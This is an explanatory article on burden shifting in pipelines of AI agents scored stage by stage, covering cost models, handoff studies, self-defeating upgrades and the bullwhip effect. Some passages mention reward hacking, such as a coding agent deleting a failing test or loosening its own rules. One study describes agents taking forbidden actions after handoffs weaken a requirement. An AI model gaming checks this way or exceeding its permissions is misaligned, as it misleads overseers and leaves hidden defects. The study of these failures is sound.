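# Burden Shifting Between Agents in Pipelines Scored Stage by Stage

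## What burden shifting between stages is

Burden shifting is a change to one step of a process that improves that step's measured performance but raises costs elsewhere by more than it saves. The term comes from environmental accounting, but the pattern can occur wherever people divide a job into steps and judge each step separately. Chains of AI agents are a recent case. An agent that works quickly and cheaply but leaves its mistakes for the next agent to find can score very well while making the whole job more expensive.

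Such a chain is a pipeline, a sequence of stages, sometimes branching, that each work on the output of earlier ones. A stage can be an AI agent (a language model that carries out a task with tools), an ordinary program, a person or a team. In March 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, described a pipeline of three agents for building software. A planner expanded a request of one to four sentences into a full product specification, and a generator wrote the application. An evaluator then clicked through the running program as a user would, and failed the work if it fell below a fixed threshold on any one of several criteria. *Position* (Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2026) describes a longer pipeline called NS2, in which one agent splits a feature request into small pieces, others write the code, and several more review it, check the quality of its tests and try out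 the result.

### Why builders score stages separately

Developers score pipelines stage by stage largely because it is faster. Automatic tests and type checks give a result on a single change within seconds or minutes, as Gorinova and colleagues point out. The most accurate signals, such as whether a reviewer accepted the work or a customer later complained, take days or weeks, and by then it is often unclear which prompt or task was responsible. Expense is another reason. *Optimas* (Wu, Sarthi and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for tuning systems built from several AI components, motivated by the expense of running the entire system for every candidate setting.

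Separate scores for each stage also help a team decide what to repair, because a failed end-to-end run shows that something broke but not where. *Asking Questions the Right Way* (2026), which presents an eight-agent system for helping people write prompts, acknowledges that no outcome its users see can be traced to a particular agent, and its logs offer separate evidence on only three of the eight. Microsoft's *Hierarchical Waterfall Evaluation of Query Classification, Retrieval & Generation* (2025) describes a team that did score stages separately. Its engineers first checked whether the system had sent each query to the right agent, then measured document retrieval only for correctly routed queries, and judged the final answers last. After sorting the errors this way, the team raised routing accuracy from the 70% range to the high 80s.

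Stage scores are useful, but problems arise when nobody checks them against the finished result. In *Component Replacement in LLM Agents*, Zhang and Chang (2026) reviewed 348 studies of decision components in agents, such as the part that selects a tool or decides when to stop. Of these, 222 reported a metric for the component itself, and 31 of those 222 reported no measure of whether the agent completed its task.

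A component's score can rise while the result of the full task gets worse. Zhang and Chang found nine comparisons that swapped a component, ran the full task and were shown to leave the rest of the agent's response unchanged. This happened in two of them. One setting of a component called SchemaRouter was better at picking data fields (0.75 against 0.59 on F1, which combines precision and recall), but the agent's answers were right 56% of the time instead of 71%. Two out of nine is not a reliable estimate of how common this is, because the reviewers did not sample their comparisons at random and few of the nine had error bars.

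### The terms

A local score is a metric or reward computed from one stage's own output, speed or cost. The global objective is the value of the finished result minus all the costs of producing it, including costs to people outside the pipeline.

Wu and colleagues give an exact condition for a stage's local score to be aligned with the global reward. For any input to the stage and any two outputs it might produce, if the local score ranks the first output at least as high as the second, the expected global reward after the later stages run must also be at least as high for the first. Their global reward depends only on the final output. To detect burden shifting, it would also have to subtract the resources the later stages used, because a checker with enough time and resources can produce the same final text from a bad draft as from a good one.

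An externality is an effect of one party's action on others that the party is neither charged nor paid for. McKean (1953), in *Sub-Optimization Criteria and Operations Research*, used a standard example from economics in which a factory burns soft coal and its neighbours pay for it in laundry bills and possibly doctors' bills. Externalities can also be beneficial, as when a firm trains machinists and the rest of society gains from their skill.

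Burden shifting is a narrower concept than externality. It is a change that improves a stage's local score but adds more burden elsewhere than it removes locally. The shift ratio is the burden added elsewhere divided by the burden removed locally. When it is above 1, the pipeline as a whole is worse off.

### A drafter and a checker

Suppose a drafting agent writes a batch of documents and a checking agent corrects them. The drafter spends x thousand tokens on the batch (tokens are the word fragments by which providers meter language models), and it must spend at least 1 thousand. More effort means fewer mistakes: it leaves 16/x defects. The checker finds and fixes every defect at 1 thousand tokens each, so the finished batch is equally good whatever x is, and only the cost varies:

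total cost = x + 16/x

The slope of this function is 1 − 16/x², which is zero at x = 4. At that point the drafter and the checker each use 4 thousand tokens, so the batch uses 8 thousand.

| Drafter's tokens (thousands) | Defects left | Checker's tokens (thousands) | Total (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 16 | 17 |
| 2 | 8 | 8 | 10 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| 8 | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| 16 | 1 | 1 | 17 |

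If the builder now scores the drafter on its own token use, the best choice by that score is x = 1. Compared with the optimum, the drafter uses 3 thousand fewer tokens and the checker uses 12 thousand more. The shift ratio is therefore 12/3 = 4, and the batch uses 17 thousand tokens instead of 8 thousand.

The shift ratio rises as the drafter's budget shrinks. Cutting the budget from a to b saves a − b and adds 16/b − 16/a, so the ratio is 16/(ab). It is 2 for a cut from 4 to 2, and 8 for a cut from 2 to 1. The last cut saves the least but causes most of the added burden. Anyone who watches only the drafter's score will miss this, because each cut improves that score.

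The checker's score depends on how the builder defines it. If the score is total tokens, it quadruples, and the checker may be blamed for the increase. If the score is tokens per defect, it stays at exactly 1. In that case, one dashboard shows a gain and the other shows no change, even though the bill has more than doubled.

The aim is to minimize the total, even if that leaves the checker some work. At the optimum, x = 4, the drafter still passes on four defects that don't count against its score, so an externality remains. Cutting the defects to one would take 16 thousand tokens of drafting and bring the total back to 17.

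### No agent has to intend it

The drafter in the example does not need to know that a checker exists. A builder who tries twenty prompts for the drafter and keeps the one that uses the fewest tokens will still end up near x = 1. Choosing between models can have the same effect, and so can reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earned reward.

Optimas uses this kind of selection. For prompts, it can rank the candidates by average local reward and keep the best; for model choices and numerical settings, it favours values with higher local reward. Wu and colleagues observe that individually well-optimised components may still work badly together, because an earlier component may lack information about which inputs suit the later ones. They therefore train the local rewards to track the global reward, and accept a change only if it also improves the global reward on a small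 validation set. Without those two precautions, and with low token use as the reward, the same procedure would favour the drafter that uses the fewest tokens, even if its drafts left the checker with far more work.

### What it resembles

The checker may use more tokens for several reasons, some of which need no remedy. Work may have moved to the stage that does it more efficiently. If cutting the drafter's use from 8 thousand tokens to 4 thousand added 2 thousand to the checker's, the shift ratio would be one half and the pipeline would save 2 thousand tokens overall. Anthropic's engineer similarly moved judging to a separate agent after finding that agents tended to praise their own work, even when it was mediocre. Tuning a separate evaluator to be sceptical proved far easier than making the generator critical of itself.

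The full pipeline cost over twenty times as much as a single agent given the same request, to build a retro game maker. But only the pipeline's game responded to the player's input, so the global objective has to include the value of the result as well as its cost. An efficient division of labour can also stop being efficient. When a stronger Claude model took over the generator's role, the evaluator became unnecessary overhead on tasks the generator could now handle reliably by itself.

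Errors can also pass down a pipeline without improving any stage's score. In *Two Calls Beat Five Agents*, Prajapati and Mohite (2026) gave school mathematics problems to a small language model. It solved 75.0% of them when asked directly but 45.0% as a five-role pipeline whose stages exchanged structured data, a drop that Prajapati and Mohite attribute to accumulating errors. When the stages exchanged plain text, it solved 82.0%. The drop is severe, but it would count as burden shifting, rather than ordinary error propagation, only if the change that produced the errors had also improved some stage's local score. In the drafter's case, harder documents might leave six defects at x = 4 instead of four, which would increase the checker's burden without reducing the drafter's.

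Free-riding is closer to burden shifting, since one party gains at the expense of others. *The problem of suboptimization*, a short online explainer, gives the example of a wolf pack in which each wolf does best individually by letting the others hunt and then coming to eat. The wolf shares in a joint reward it did not help to earn, whereas the drafter has its own reward and earns it by doing exactly what that reward measures. Scoring each stage separately is a common remedy for free-riding, so a builder who adopts it may replace free-riding with burden shifting.

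Finally, reward hacking means raising a score without doing what the score stands for. Gorinova and colleagues separate the checks that a coding system can rewrite, such as its own tests, from those it cannot, such as a human reviewer's comments. In NS2, the agent itself writes and maintains some of the rules that constrain it. An agent that loosened one of these rules to pass would be hacking its metric. The drafter at x = 1 is not reward hacking, because it did use 1 thousand tokens and an auditor would find every figure in its score correct. Some behavior is both reward hacking and burden shifting, as when a coding agent deletes a failing test, which falsifies its own score and leaves the bug for someone else.

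### Where the idea comes from

"Burden shifting" is a term from life cycle assessment, the practice of adding up a product's environmental effects from raw material to disposal. According to Guinée, Heijungs and colleagues (2010), in *Life cycle assessment*, the method grew in the 1970s from the analysis of energy use alone into a broader analysis of environmental burdens. Covering every stage matters because a study of driving alone would show that aluminium body panels make a car lighter and lower its fuel use, but would miss the large amount of energy needed to smelt the metal.

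According to ISO 14040, the international standard reproduced in the Bahamas Bureau of Standards & Quality's *Environmental management*, one benefit of the whole-life view is that it can reveal when a potential burden shifts between life cycle stages or individual processes. How much it reveals depends on where the analyst draws the system boundary. The European Space Agency (ESA) uses a stricter wording, in which reducing impacts at one stage leads to larger increases elsewhere. This stricter sense corresponds to a shift ratio above 1 and is the one that carries over to agent pipelines.

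Operations researchers, who use scientific method to choose among ways of reaching a goal, had met the same difficulty earlier under another name. In *Sub-Optimization in Operations Problems*, Hitch (1953) complained that analysts tended to adopt the first plausible measure of success, and argued that analysts who calculate with the wrong measure answer the wrong question. McKean, Hitch's colleague at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed the argument in a lecture that April.

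McKean used "sub-optimization" neutrally, for any choice made below the top level of an organisation. He thought such choices unavoidable, since no head office can weigh every alternative at once. The word has since come to mean the failure he was warning about, which is optimising a part by its own criterion in a way that leaves the whole short of its optimum. This meaning is broader than burden shifting, because it also covers choices that forgo a benefit to other parts. In McKean's example, a delivery department chose air freight and so gave up the advertising space on the sides of the firm's trucks.

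His lecture gives many examples of local scores. A sales department maximises sales per dollar of selling expense, a foreman minimises the month's rejects, and a government office counts letters written per typist. The delivery department is most like the drafter. If it is told to find the cheapest way to reach every customer within 48 hours, it may count only its own costs, although its use of trucks can force other departments to send their goods in smaller, more expensive rail shipments. The department feels its own costs directly and is less likely to consider theirs.

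Hitch had already compared this with the gap between a factory's private costs and the costs to society. McKean noted that economists usually advised making the factory bear the major indirect costs of what it does. Large firms have tried something similar by setting internal prices between divisions. Enzer (1975) explains in *The Static Theory of Transfer Pricing* that they do this because a firm does not necessarily reach its optimum when each division finds its own.

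## How a stage that scores well makes later stages worse

Agents in a pipeline affect each other mainly through the text, code or data that one passes to the next, so a stage that harms a later one usually does so through its output. Sometimes the output leaves out something the later stage needs. Other times it scores better on the stage's own measure but becomes less useful to the stage that works from it.

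Tests of single stages can miss both problems. *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline* (2026) gave agents the steps of a data analysis separately and then as one sequence. Agents that mostly passed two of the steps in isolation passed them less often when running the whole analysis. No agent passed the body-tracking step, even by itself, but errors in that step don't fully explain the failures in the full sequence. The final stage still failed in every trial when the researchers inserted correct body-tracking data into the agents' pipelines.

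### Information dropped at a handoff

Suppose a word problem states that Ann has three times as many apples as Ben, and that together they have 24. The first stage of a pipeline is instructed to list the numerical quantities and the question. It writes "3; 24; how many apples does Ben have?", which would pass any check against that instruction. The next stage has to solve the problem from the list alone, and it can only guess because the list leaves out how 3 relates to 24.

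*The Decomposition Tax* (Bu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) measured how much accuracy pipelines lose in such handoffs. Each pipeline was run in two versions. In the strict version, every stage after the first received only the previous stage's output. In the full version, it also received the original problem. The model, stages, prompts and cap on output length stayed the same, so the "tax" is the full version's accuracy minus the strict version's. The study tested 21 open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) on two mathematics benchmarks, MATH-500 and GSM-Hard, which is a harder rewrite of a set of school word problems. Each combination of model, pipeline and benchmark used 200 problems.

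The largest loss was 40.5 percentage points, for Google's gemma-3-12B in a four-stage pipeline on MATH-500. The model solved 55.5% of 200 problems in the full version and 15.0% in the strict one. One of the study's quality rules would exclude this result because two runs of the full version contained an empty intermediate message, but those runs can change the figure by at most one point. Twenty models ran the same pipeline on each benchmark, and the loss was too large to attribute to chance for 17 of them on MATH-500 and 16 on GSM-Hard.

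How much a pipeline lost depended heavily on what its prompts told a stage to pass on. Some prompts asked only for "the numerical quantities given and exactly what is asked", which Bu and colleagues call a condensing interface. The mean loss there was 15.2 points over 76 tests. At preserving interfaces, where the stage restated the problem more fully, it was 3.9 points over 42 tests. These averages mix two differences, since the condensing stages also wrote lists and the preserving ones wrote prose. A further experiment separated the two in a three-stage pipeline. For gemma-3-12B on MATH-500, the losses in points were:

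| What the stage passes on | As prose | As a list |
|---|---|---|
| Quantities, question and relationships | 4.5 | 7.0 |
| Quantities and question only | 11.5 | 36.5 |

The two list prompts differ only in a clause asking for "every relationship stated between them". Adding it cut Gemma-3-12B's loss from 36.5 points to 7.0. It also reduced the loss on all nine models tested on MATH-500 and on three of four on GSM-Hard. Gemma-3-12B is an extreme case, though. Averaged over the nine models, what the stage kept made a difference of 6.3 points, and the choice of list or prose made a difference of 5.2. Some of the loss also came from the mathematical wording of the prompts. When Bu and colleagues rewrote this pipeline's condensing list prompts without that vocabulary, the loss shrank by at least 11.5 points on every model that had a loss.

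Bu and colleagues tested whether the full version does better only because its longer prompts give the model more to compute with. In a placebo run on GSM-Hard with three models, they showed the later stages the original problem with every word, or all but one, blanked out. This supplied at least 60% of the extra tokens, but accuracy fell by 0.5 to 1.0 points. Showing half the words recovered almost none of the lost accuracy, and showing three quarters recovered between 15% and 40% of it. A stage seems to need nearly the whole problem, perhaps because one missing relationship is enough to spoil a solution. They did not run a placebo on MATH-500, and no test gave the strict pipeline the same number of extra tokens for further reasoning.

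Both benchmarks are mathematical, and the loss was smaller in all four comparisons on the one other task that gave clean results. Even the full version does not make the pipeline a good idea. A single call to gemma-3-12B solved 79.5% of MATH-500. Where a single call beat the strict pipeline by more than five points, showing the problem again to every stage closed a median of 63% of the gap.

The full version used a median of 1.17 times as many tokens as the strict version, so a builder who scored stages by token use would prefer the strict one and save about 15% of the tokens. Whether that is burden shifting depends on the value of a correct answer, because the saving and the damage must be in the same unit to calculate the shift ratio.

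The drafter and checker example shows how such a loss distorts even a count of the whole pipeline's tokens. Originally, the checker found and fixed all 16/x defects. Suppose it receives only the draft, and half the defects are omissions it cannot detect. It now uses 8/x thousand tokens, and 8/x defects reach the finished batch. Total token use is x + 8/x thousand, which is lowest at about x = 2.8 instead of x = 4. If each surviving defect harms the user as much as using another 1 thousand tokens would, the best value of x is still 4. A builder who minimises total token use would therefore cut the drafter's budget too far, because that total leaves out the defects the checker missed.

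### Where a repair helps

A builder who can show the original problem to only one later stage may do better to choose the stage after a lossy handoff than the earliest one. Bu and colleagues tested this with a pipeline whose first handoff kept the relationships and whose second handoff dropped them. On all seven models and both benchmarks, showing the problem to the stage after the lossy handoff worked better than showing it to the stage before. For gemma-3-12B on MATH-500, showing the problem to every stage recovered 25.0 points of accuracy. Showing it only to the stage after the lossy handoff recovered 23.5 points, while showing it only to the stage before lowered accuracy by 2.5 points.

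The earlier repair fails to help because the stage before the gap already has the relationships, and its prompt still makes it leave them out. It is less clear why the repair does harm, but on MATH-500 it was worse than no repair on all seven models, by 0.5 to 7 points. On GSM-Hard it was worse on three of the seven.

Bu and colleagues also hoped to predict from the prompts alone which stage would do worse. Their rule was that a condensing handoff would hurt a receiving stage that must output only an arithmetic expression but not one that may reason step by step first, presumably because a stage that can reason might work out what is missing. They sealed their predictions before running two new pipelines, and the rule failed. In one of these pipelines, gemma-3-12B gained 9.0 points when the expression-only stage was shown the problem again and 46.0 when the reasoning stage was. Showing it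 to the reasoning stage produced the larger gain on all four models. Of the four predictions meant to decide between this rule and a simpler rival, three failed and the fourth was void.

The loss plausibly falls on whichever stage does the substantive reasoning, since that stage most needs the missing facts. The experiment can't confirm this, because the stage that solved the problem was also free to reason. For now, to find that stage, a builder has to restore the problem to one stage at a time and measure the result, an approach closely related to counterfactual replay. This is still necessary with newer models, since Gemma-4-12B solved 86.5% of MATH-500 in a single call but lost 37.0 points in the strict four-stage pipeline.

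A later stage that is given the source may still not rely on it. In *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied a drafter and a reviewer that had its own evidence, such as retrieved passages or a database schema. They first found 2,667 cases in which the reviewer reliably answered correctly from that evidence alone. When it also saw the drafter's message, it got 297 of them (11%) wrong. In the worst combination of model and benchmark, the figure was 32%. In 77 of the 82 reversals they audited, the reviewer gave exactly the same wrong answer as the drafter.

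Neither relabelling the draft as unverified tool output nor telling the reviewer to put its evidence first made a detectable difference. Hiding all drafts is no solution, because removing a correct draft lowered accuracy by more than 20 points. A stronger drafter reduced reversals but did not eliminate them. Most experiments used gpt-4o-mini, a small and now old model, as the drafter, so the rates would probably be lower in a current pipeline. Still, the result is a caveat to the running example, where the checker never accepts a defect as correct.

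### Summaries of summaries

In the word problem, the first stage was given the missing relationship but did not pass it on. A stage may also fail to pass on a fact because it has not worked it out yet. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) examined this with 56 small text games whose rules are hidden from the player. An agent that knows none of the rules fails, while one that reads a 300-character statement of them almost always succeeds. Liu compared a single agent that played eight rounds and kept its full history with a chain of eight agents that each played one round, then wrote a note of at most 300 characters for the next.

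All six models did worse in the chain. GPT-6 Astra, the strongest, averaged 4.57 out of 5 in the later rounds when it kept its history and 4.12 when it relied on notes. For four of the models, a chain of eight agents ended up about where a single agent stood after four rounds, and the other two did somewhat worse.

Liu then tested the possible causes separately. A new agent with the full record of earlier rounds did as well as one that had played them, so replacing the agent did not hurt performance. Fitting the record into 300 characters did some harm, but for the two strongest models, most of the loss came from writing each note from the previous note instead of the full record. In the ten games where each model's performance dropped most, letting the note writer consult the full record recovered 82% of the loss for GPT-6 Astra and 70% for GPT-6.1 Sol, with notes still limited to 300 characters.

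Better instructions to the writer barely helped. Liu asked for evidence, for a revision of the inherited note, and for a ledger of what the agent had confirmed and ruled out, but none of these helped nearly as much as giving the writer the record. The single clause that rescued gemma-3-12B only had to make a stage keep a relationship it had just read, but no prompt can make an agent report a rule that takes several rounds to discover when the agent has seen only one. Scoring each agent's note would also tend to miss the problem, because every note may be a fair summary of what its writer knew.

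A handoff can even mention a requirement but no longer treat it as binding. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used synthetic office tasks in which a requirement, such as a security review, had to be met before an agent could act. A reviewing agent correctly identified the requirement in every case. A second call wrote the handoff, and a third chose an action without seeing the full policy. When the handoff kept the requirement in its original form, no agent took a forbidden action. After several rounds of compression, 97.2% of the handoffs no longer treated the requirement as binding, though many still mentioned it, and 31.9% of the runs ended in a forbidden action. Handoffs that deferred the matter to someone else weakened the requirement less often, in 76.7% of cases, but 60.8% of those runs ended in a forbidden action.

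Sun and colleagues then replayed 64 weakened handoffs with and without repairs. Restoring the full description, including who could resolve the matter and what the agent might do meanwhile, raised recognition of the requirement from 6.2% to 99.2% and cut forbidden actions from 85.2% to zero. Prompting the last agent to check for authorisation cut forbidden actions to 1.6% but left the handoffs as defective as before, so a team that looked only at the final action would have thought the pipeline sound. The researchers designed the kinds of pressure that weakened the handoffs, so these percentages are poor estimates of how often such failures happen in ordinary use.

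Weak evidence also suggests that a local score can rise as the underlying material gets worse. Rahman (2026), in *Evidence-State Reliability Under Controlled Degradation*, gave a three-stage pipeline 60 cases based on consumer complaints, with the evidence either intact or damaged in one of three ways. In all nine comparisons, damaging the evidence led to more outputs in the correct format but fewer successful stages, although three of the nine gains in format could be due to chance. The study used only one model, and that model's own output determined whether a stage counted as successful. Still, the results show why a format check is a poor substitute for a content check.

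### An upgrade that harms its user

In the cases so far, the earlier stage passed on too little. An earlier stage can also become more accurate by its own test and still make a later stage worse. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) gave the first formal account of this effect in *Fixes That Fail* and called it a self-defeating improvement. Their account covers systems of separately trained models, such as a depth estimator that feeds a pedestrian detector in a self-driving car.

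Let v be the upstream model and w a downstream model that uses its output. Each has a test loss, a measure of error on a fixed test set. Engineers replace v with v′ and then retrain w on the new output, which gives w′. The improvement is self-defeating if v′ has no higher loss than v, but w′ has a higher loss than w. The definition requires retraining to rule out cases where the downstream model does worse merely because it had learned to work with the old output, a problem that a routine update would fix.

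The definition requires only that at least one downstream model get worse. An upstream model that feeds many downstream models could harm one and help the rest, and the shift ratio might then be well below 1. But if only one downstream model uses the upstream output, and that output has no value of its own, any harm to the downstream model is a net loss.

To find out where the harm comes from, Wu, Guo and colleagues split the downstream error into parts. Their decomposition uses four levels of expected loss on the downstream task:

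- L* is the lowest loss that any system could reach.
- L₁ is the lowest loss that any downstream model could reach from the output of this upstream model.
- L₂ is the lowest loss that the chosen type of downstream model could reach from that output.
- L is the loss of the downstream model that training actually produced.

The distance from the best possible system is then

L − L* = (L₁ − L*) + (L₂ − L₁) + (L − L₂)

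The bracketed terms are the upstream error, the downstream approximation error and the downstream estimation error. The intermediate levels cancel, so the sum is exact. If an upgrade raises L, at least one of these terms must have grown.

Upstream error grows when the new output contains less of what the later task needs. Suppose an image model learns to separate cats from dogs more cleanly by giving all dogs nearly the same representation. A later model that has to tell dog breeds apart loses the differences it relied on, and retraining it won't bring them back. The list of quantities in the word problem also leaves out information that the later stage needs.

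Approximation error grows when the upstream output contains the needed information but the downstream model is the wrong type to use it. In an example from the paper, an upstream model predicts the positions of points on a plane, and a downstream model separates two classes of points with a straight line. Upgrading the upstream model moves the predicted points closer to their true positions, but the true boundary between the classes is curved. The old errors happened to make the classes easier to divide with a line.

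Estimation error grows when a suitable downstream model exists but training fails to find it. In another example, the downstream model can draw curved boundaries, so it could in principle handle the upgraded positions. But the boundary it now needs is more complex, and it has only six labelled points to learn from, so it learns a worse boundary than before.

With two upstream models, the downstream model may also depend on how their errors fit together. The paper calls a poor fit "upstream compatibility error". For example, the upstream models might make opposite mistakes that the downstream model has learned to cancel out, so correcting one of them removes the pattern it relies on. Alternatively, the upgrade may make one upstream model agree with the other on every case, so the downstream model no longer gets separate information from each.

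### The stereo camera experiment

Wu, Guo and colleagues tested the idea on a system that detects cars and pedestrians using a pair of cameras. The first model estimates disparity, the shift of each point between the left and right images. Nearby objects shift more, so the system can convert disparity into distance and build a three-dimensional cloud of points. Detectors then search the cloud for cars or pedestrians.

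The original disparity model was trained to minimise error in distance, and the upgraded one to minimise error in disparity. The upgrade reduced disparity error on the test from 1.28 to 1.21. But when the researchers retrained the car detectors on the new output, average precision, a detection score where higher is better, fell slightly, from 39.91 to 38.75 for one type of detector and from 33.64 to 32.78 for another.

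The upgrade probably hurt detection because it improved the wrong part of the picture. Within 20 metres, the disparity error fell from 1.32 to 1.21. Beyond 20 metres it rose from about 1.1 to 1.2, and most cars in the data were relatively far away. Upstream error therefore increased at the points the car detectors needed, because the local score gave those points too little weight. Greater accuracy was not itself harmful, since the first detector scored 68.06 with perfect disparity values. The drops of about one point are small, and the results have no error bars, so the car experiment alone is modest evidence.

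The pedestrian results are more striking and have a different explanation. The test counted only pedestrians within 20 metres, where the upgrade had improved the disparity estimates, yet the first detector's score fell from 34.42 to 27.64. The second detector's score barely changed on the same measure, but it fell about two points when the test compared positions seen from above. The researchers suspected the training data, which included distant pedestrians whose outlines had become noisier. When they retrained both detectors on nearby pedestrians only, the upgrade raised the first detector's score from 30.53 to 34.20 and the second's from 44.10 to 46.14.

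So the information about nearby pedestrians had improved, but the detectors had been unable to learn from it. Even after the repair, the first detector only returned to about its score before the upgrade, at 34.20 against 34.42. The repair also required the detectors' owners to train them differently, while the upstream model's owners would get the credit for a lower disparity error.

### Upgrades in language-model pipelines

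Few studies of language models reproduce this test in full, because builders usually do not retrain the models in a pipeline after each change. Systems that search for documents and then write an answer from them offer a partial comparison. A retriever is usually scored on finding relevant passages, but the answering model also has to handle the irrelevant ones it returns.

Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, told models to answer only if a passage contained the answer, then measured how likely they were to answer anyway from an irrelevant passage. Irrelevant passages from stronger retrievers misled the models more. Adding a second model to reorder the results, a standard way to improve search, made the irrelevant passages near the top even more misleading. Presumably, an irrelevant passage that a better search system wrongly ranks highly is also more likely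 to mislead the model that reads it. The experiment covered only irrelevant passages, though. A better retriever also finds more relevant ones, so the answers may improve overall.

Other results point to the same mismatch between scores. In *DOTRAG* (2026), the search method that found the largest share of correct items in three tests lost that advantage once a language model wrote the answers. *Redefining Retrieval Evaluation in the Era of LLMs* (2025) proposes a retrieval score that also accounts for distracting results. Its rank correlation with final accuracy was 36% higher than that of nDCG, a standard score that rewards putting relevant results first.

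The closest match to the formal definition comes from distillation, in which a small "student" model trains on solutions written by a larger "teacher". This pipeline produces a model rather than doing a task, but the downstream model does retrain after the upstream one changes. *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2025) compares students of several sizes trained on mathematics solutions from a teacher with either 72 billion or 3 billion parameters. The smallest student, with half a billion parameters, averaged 16.9 after learning from the large teacher and 20.4 after learning from the small one. A student with 7 billion parameters did better with the large teacher, averaging 48.9 compared with 42.3 with the small one.

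That pattern resembles approximation error, in that a student too small to follow the better solutions can't benefit from them. A mixture of both teachers' solutions worked better than either alone for a 3-billion-parameter student. However, *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) finds that when one teacher is much better than the other, the benefit of the stronger teacher generally outweighs any difficulty in learning from it.

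The evidence is weaker when no model is retrained. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) gave partial reasoning from 12 open models to two much weaker ones and recorded how often the weaker models could finish the problem. More accurate models tended to leave less helpful reasoning (correlation −0.39). GPT-OSS-120B ranked first in accuracy and eleventh in helpfulness. But Kimi-K2-Thinking ranked third in accuracy and first in helpfulness, so the trade-off does not always hold.

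*When Agents Disagree* (2026), where one agent selects the best of several answers, may offer a parallel to compatibility error. A team that included a weaker model did better than a team of strong models, perhaps because the strong models' answers were too similar for the selector to tell apart. The researchers had not planned this comparison and treat it as exploratory.

Upgrading an agent can still be worthwhile. *IF-MAP* (2026) reports that replacing one agent with a stronger model helped on average in tests on six workflows. Choosing the agent with the study's own method produced about twice the gain of choosing at random.

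In nearly all the experiments above, the stages followed their instructions or trained for accuracy, and nobody rewarded them for saving effort. The results show that harm can pass from one stage to the next and how large it can be, but not that agents learn to pass it on because doing so is rewarded. *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026) comes closer to showing this. It compared two versions of the same teacher model, one of which had extra training with a penalty for long answers. The penalised teacher wrote much shorter solutions and was about as accurate as the other (58.92 against 58.98), but its student scored 56.88, while the other teacher's student scored 58.96. Judged by its own score, the penalised teacher was a clear improvement, much like the drafter on a smaller budget, and the penalty did not take the student's performance into account.

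## How later stages push costs back onto earlier ones

A later stage can also burden earlier ones by making erratic demands, sending back good work, or declining work that is ready. Better incentives will not always help, because misjudgement or a lack of capacity can cause the same problems as a badly chosen score.

### Erratic orders

In a supply chain, goods flow from the factory through wholesalers to the shop, and orders flow back. Even when shoppers buy at a fairly steady rate, the orders reaching the factory may swing widely, because orders to a supplier vary more than the buyer's own sales and the variation grows with each step away from the customer. Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang (1997), in *Information Distortion in a Supply Chain*, call this the bullwhip effect. Procter & Gamble, for example, found that distributors' orders for nappies varied more than consumer demand could explain.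 Manufacturers pay for these swings through overtime, spare capacity, storage and rush shipping.

Lee and colleagues start from a case with no bullwhip effect. Demand follows a stable pattern, the supplier can always deliver after a fixed delay, placing an order costs nothing extra, and the price never changes. The buyer then does best by keeping its stock plus outstanding orders at a fixed level. Each order simply replaces the last period's sales, so orders vary exactly as much as sales do. Dropping the four conditions one at a time gives four causes of the effect:

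- **Forecasting from recent demand.** The buyer takes a rise in sales as a sign of more to come and orders extra.
- **Rationing.** Buyers who expect a shortage order more than they need, hoping for a larger share.
- **Batching.** If every order carries a fixed cost, the buyer orders rarely and in large lots.
- **Price changes.** Buyers stock up when the price is low and then stop ordering for a while.

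For the first cause, Lee and colleagues prove that a buyer who minimises its own costs will amplify demand. Suppose each period's demand is a constant, plus a fraction ρ of the previous period's demand, plus random noise. Let n be the delivery delay in periods plus one. If the latest demand is D and the one before it was D′, the buyer's cheapest order is

order = D + [ρ(1 − ρⁿ)/(1 − ρ)] × (D − D′)

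The first term replaces what the buyer has just sold, and the second adjusts its stock to the new forecast. With ρ = 0.5 and a delay of three periods, the bracket is about 0.94. If sales rise from 8 to 12, the buyer therefore orders almost 16. Their variance formula simplifies to

variance of orders ÷ variance of sales = 1 + 2ρ(1 − ρⁿ)(1 − ρⁿ⁺¹)/(1 − ρ)

When the correlation between demand in successive periods is ρ = 0.5, the variance of the buyer's orders is 1.75 times the variance of demand with no delay, and about 2.8 times with a delay of three periods. The proof assumes that the buyer can return surplus stock for free, which makes large swings cheaper for the buyer than they usually are. It also covers only the variance of orders, while a shift ratio would require knowing what the swings cost the supplier and how much the buyer saved by causing them.

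### The beer game with people

A buyer can also cause the swings by mistake. *Modeling Managerial Behavior* (Sterman, 1987), a working paper that became a well-known article in 1989, studied this with the Beer Distribution Game. Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week, every player decides how many cases of beer to order or, at the factory, to brew. A case in stock costs $0.50 a week, and a case owed to a customer costs $1.00. Orders and shipments take weeks to arrive, the players may not confer, and only the retailer sees what customers buy. Customers ask for four cases a week, then eight from week 5 on.

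That single step disrupted the teams' ordering. In the 11 games that Sterman analysed, factory orders peaked at an average of 32 cases a week, and their variance was 5.5 times that of the retailers' orders. The average team's costs were ten times the lowest that a simple ordering rule could reach with the same limited information. Sterman had discarded 37 other games because of bookkeeping errors. Those teams tended to do slightly worse, so the results probably overstate how well the players did.

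Sterman then fitted an ordering rule to each player's decisions:

order = expected demand + α × (target − stock − β × goods on order)

Here α is the share of any shortfall that the player tries to correct each week, and β is the share of goods already on order that the player takes into account. The best value for both is 1. The average β was 0.34, and only five of the 44 players had a β above two-thirds.

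A low β makes a player order the same goods repeatedly. Suppose a factory is 12 cases short, corrects two-thirds of the shortfall each week and waits three weeks for new beer. If it ignores what it has already ordered, it orders 8 extra cases in each of the three weeks, 24 in all. If it counts its earlier orders, it orders about 8 extra cases, then 3, then 1. One real player behaved much like the factory that ignores its earlier orders. The player's orders peaked at 50 cases a week, and the stock later reached 69 cases.

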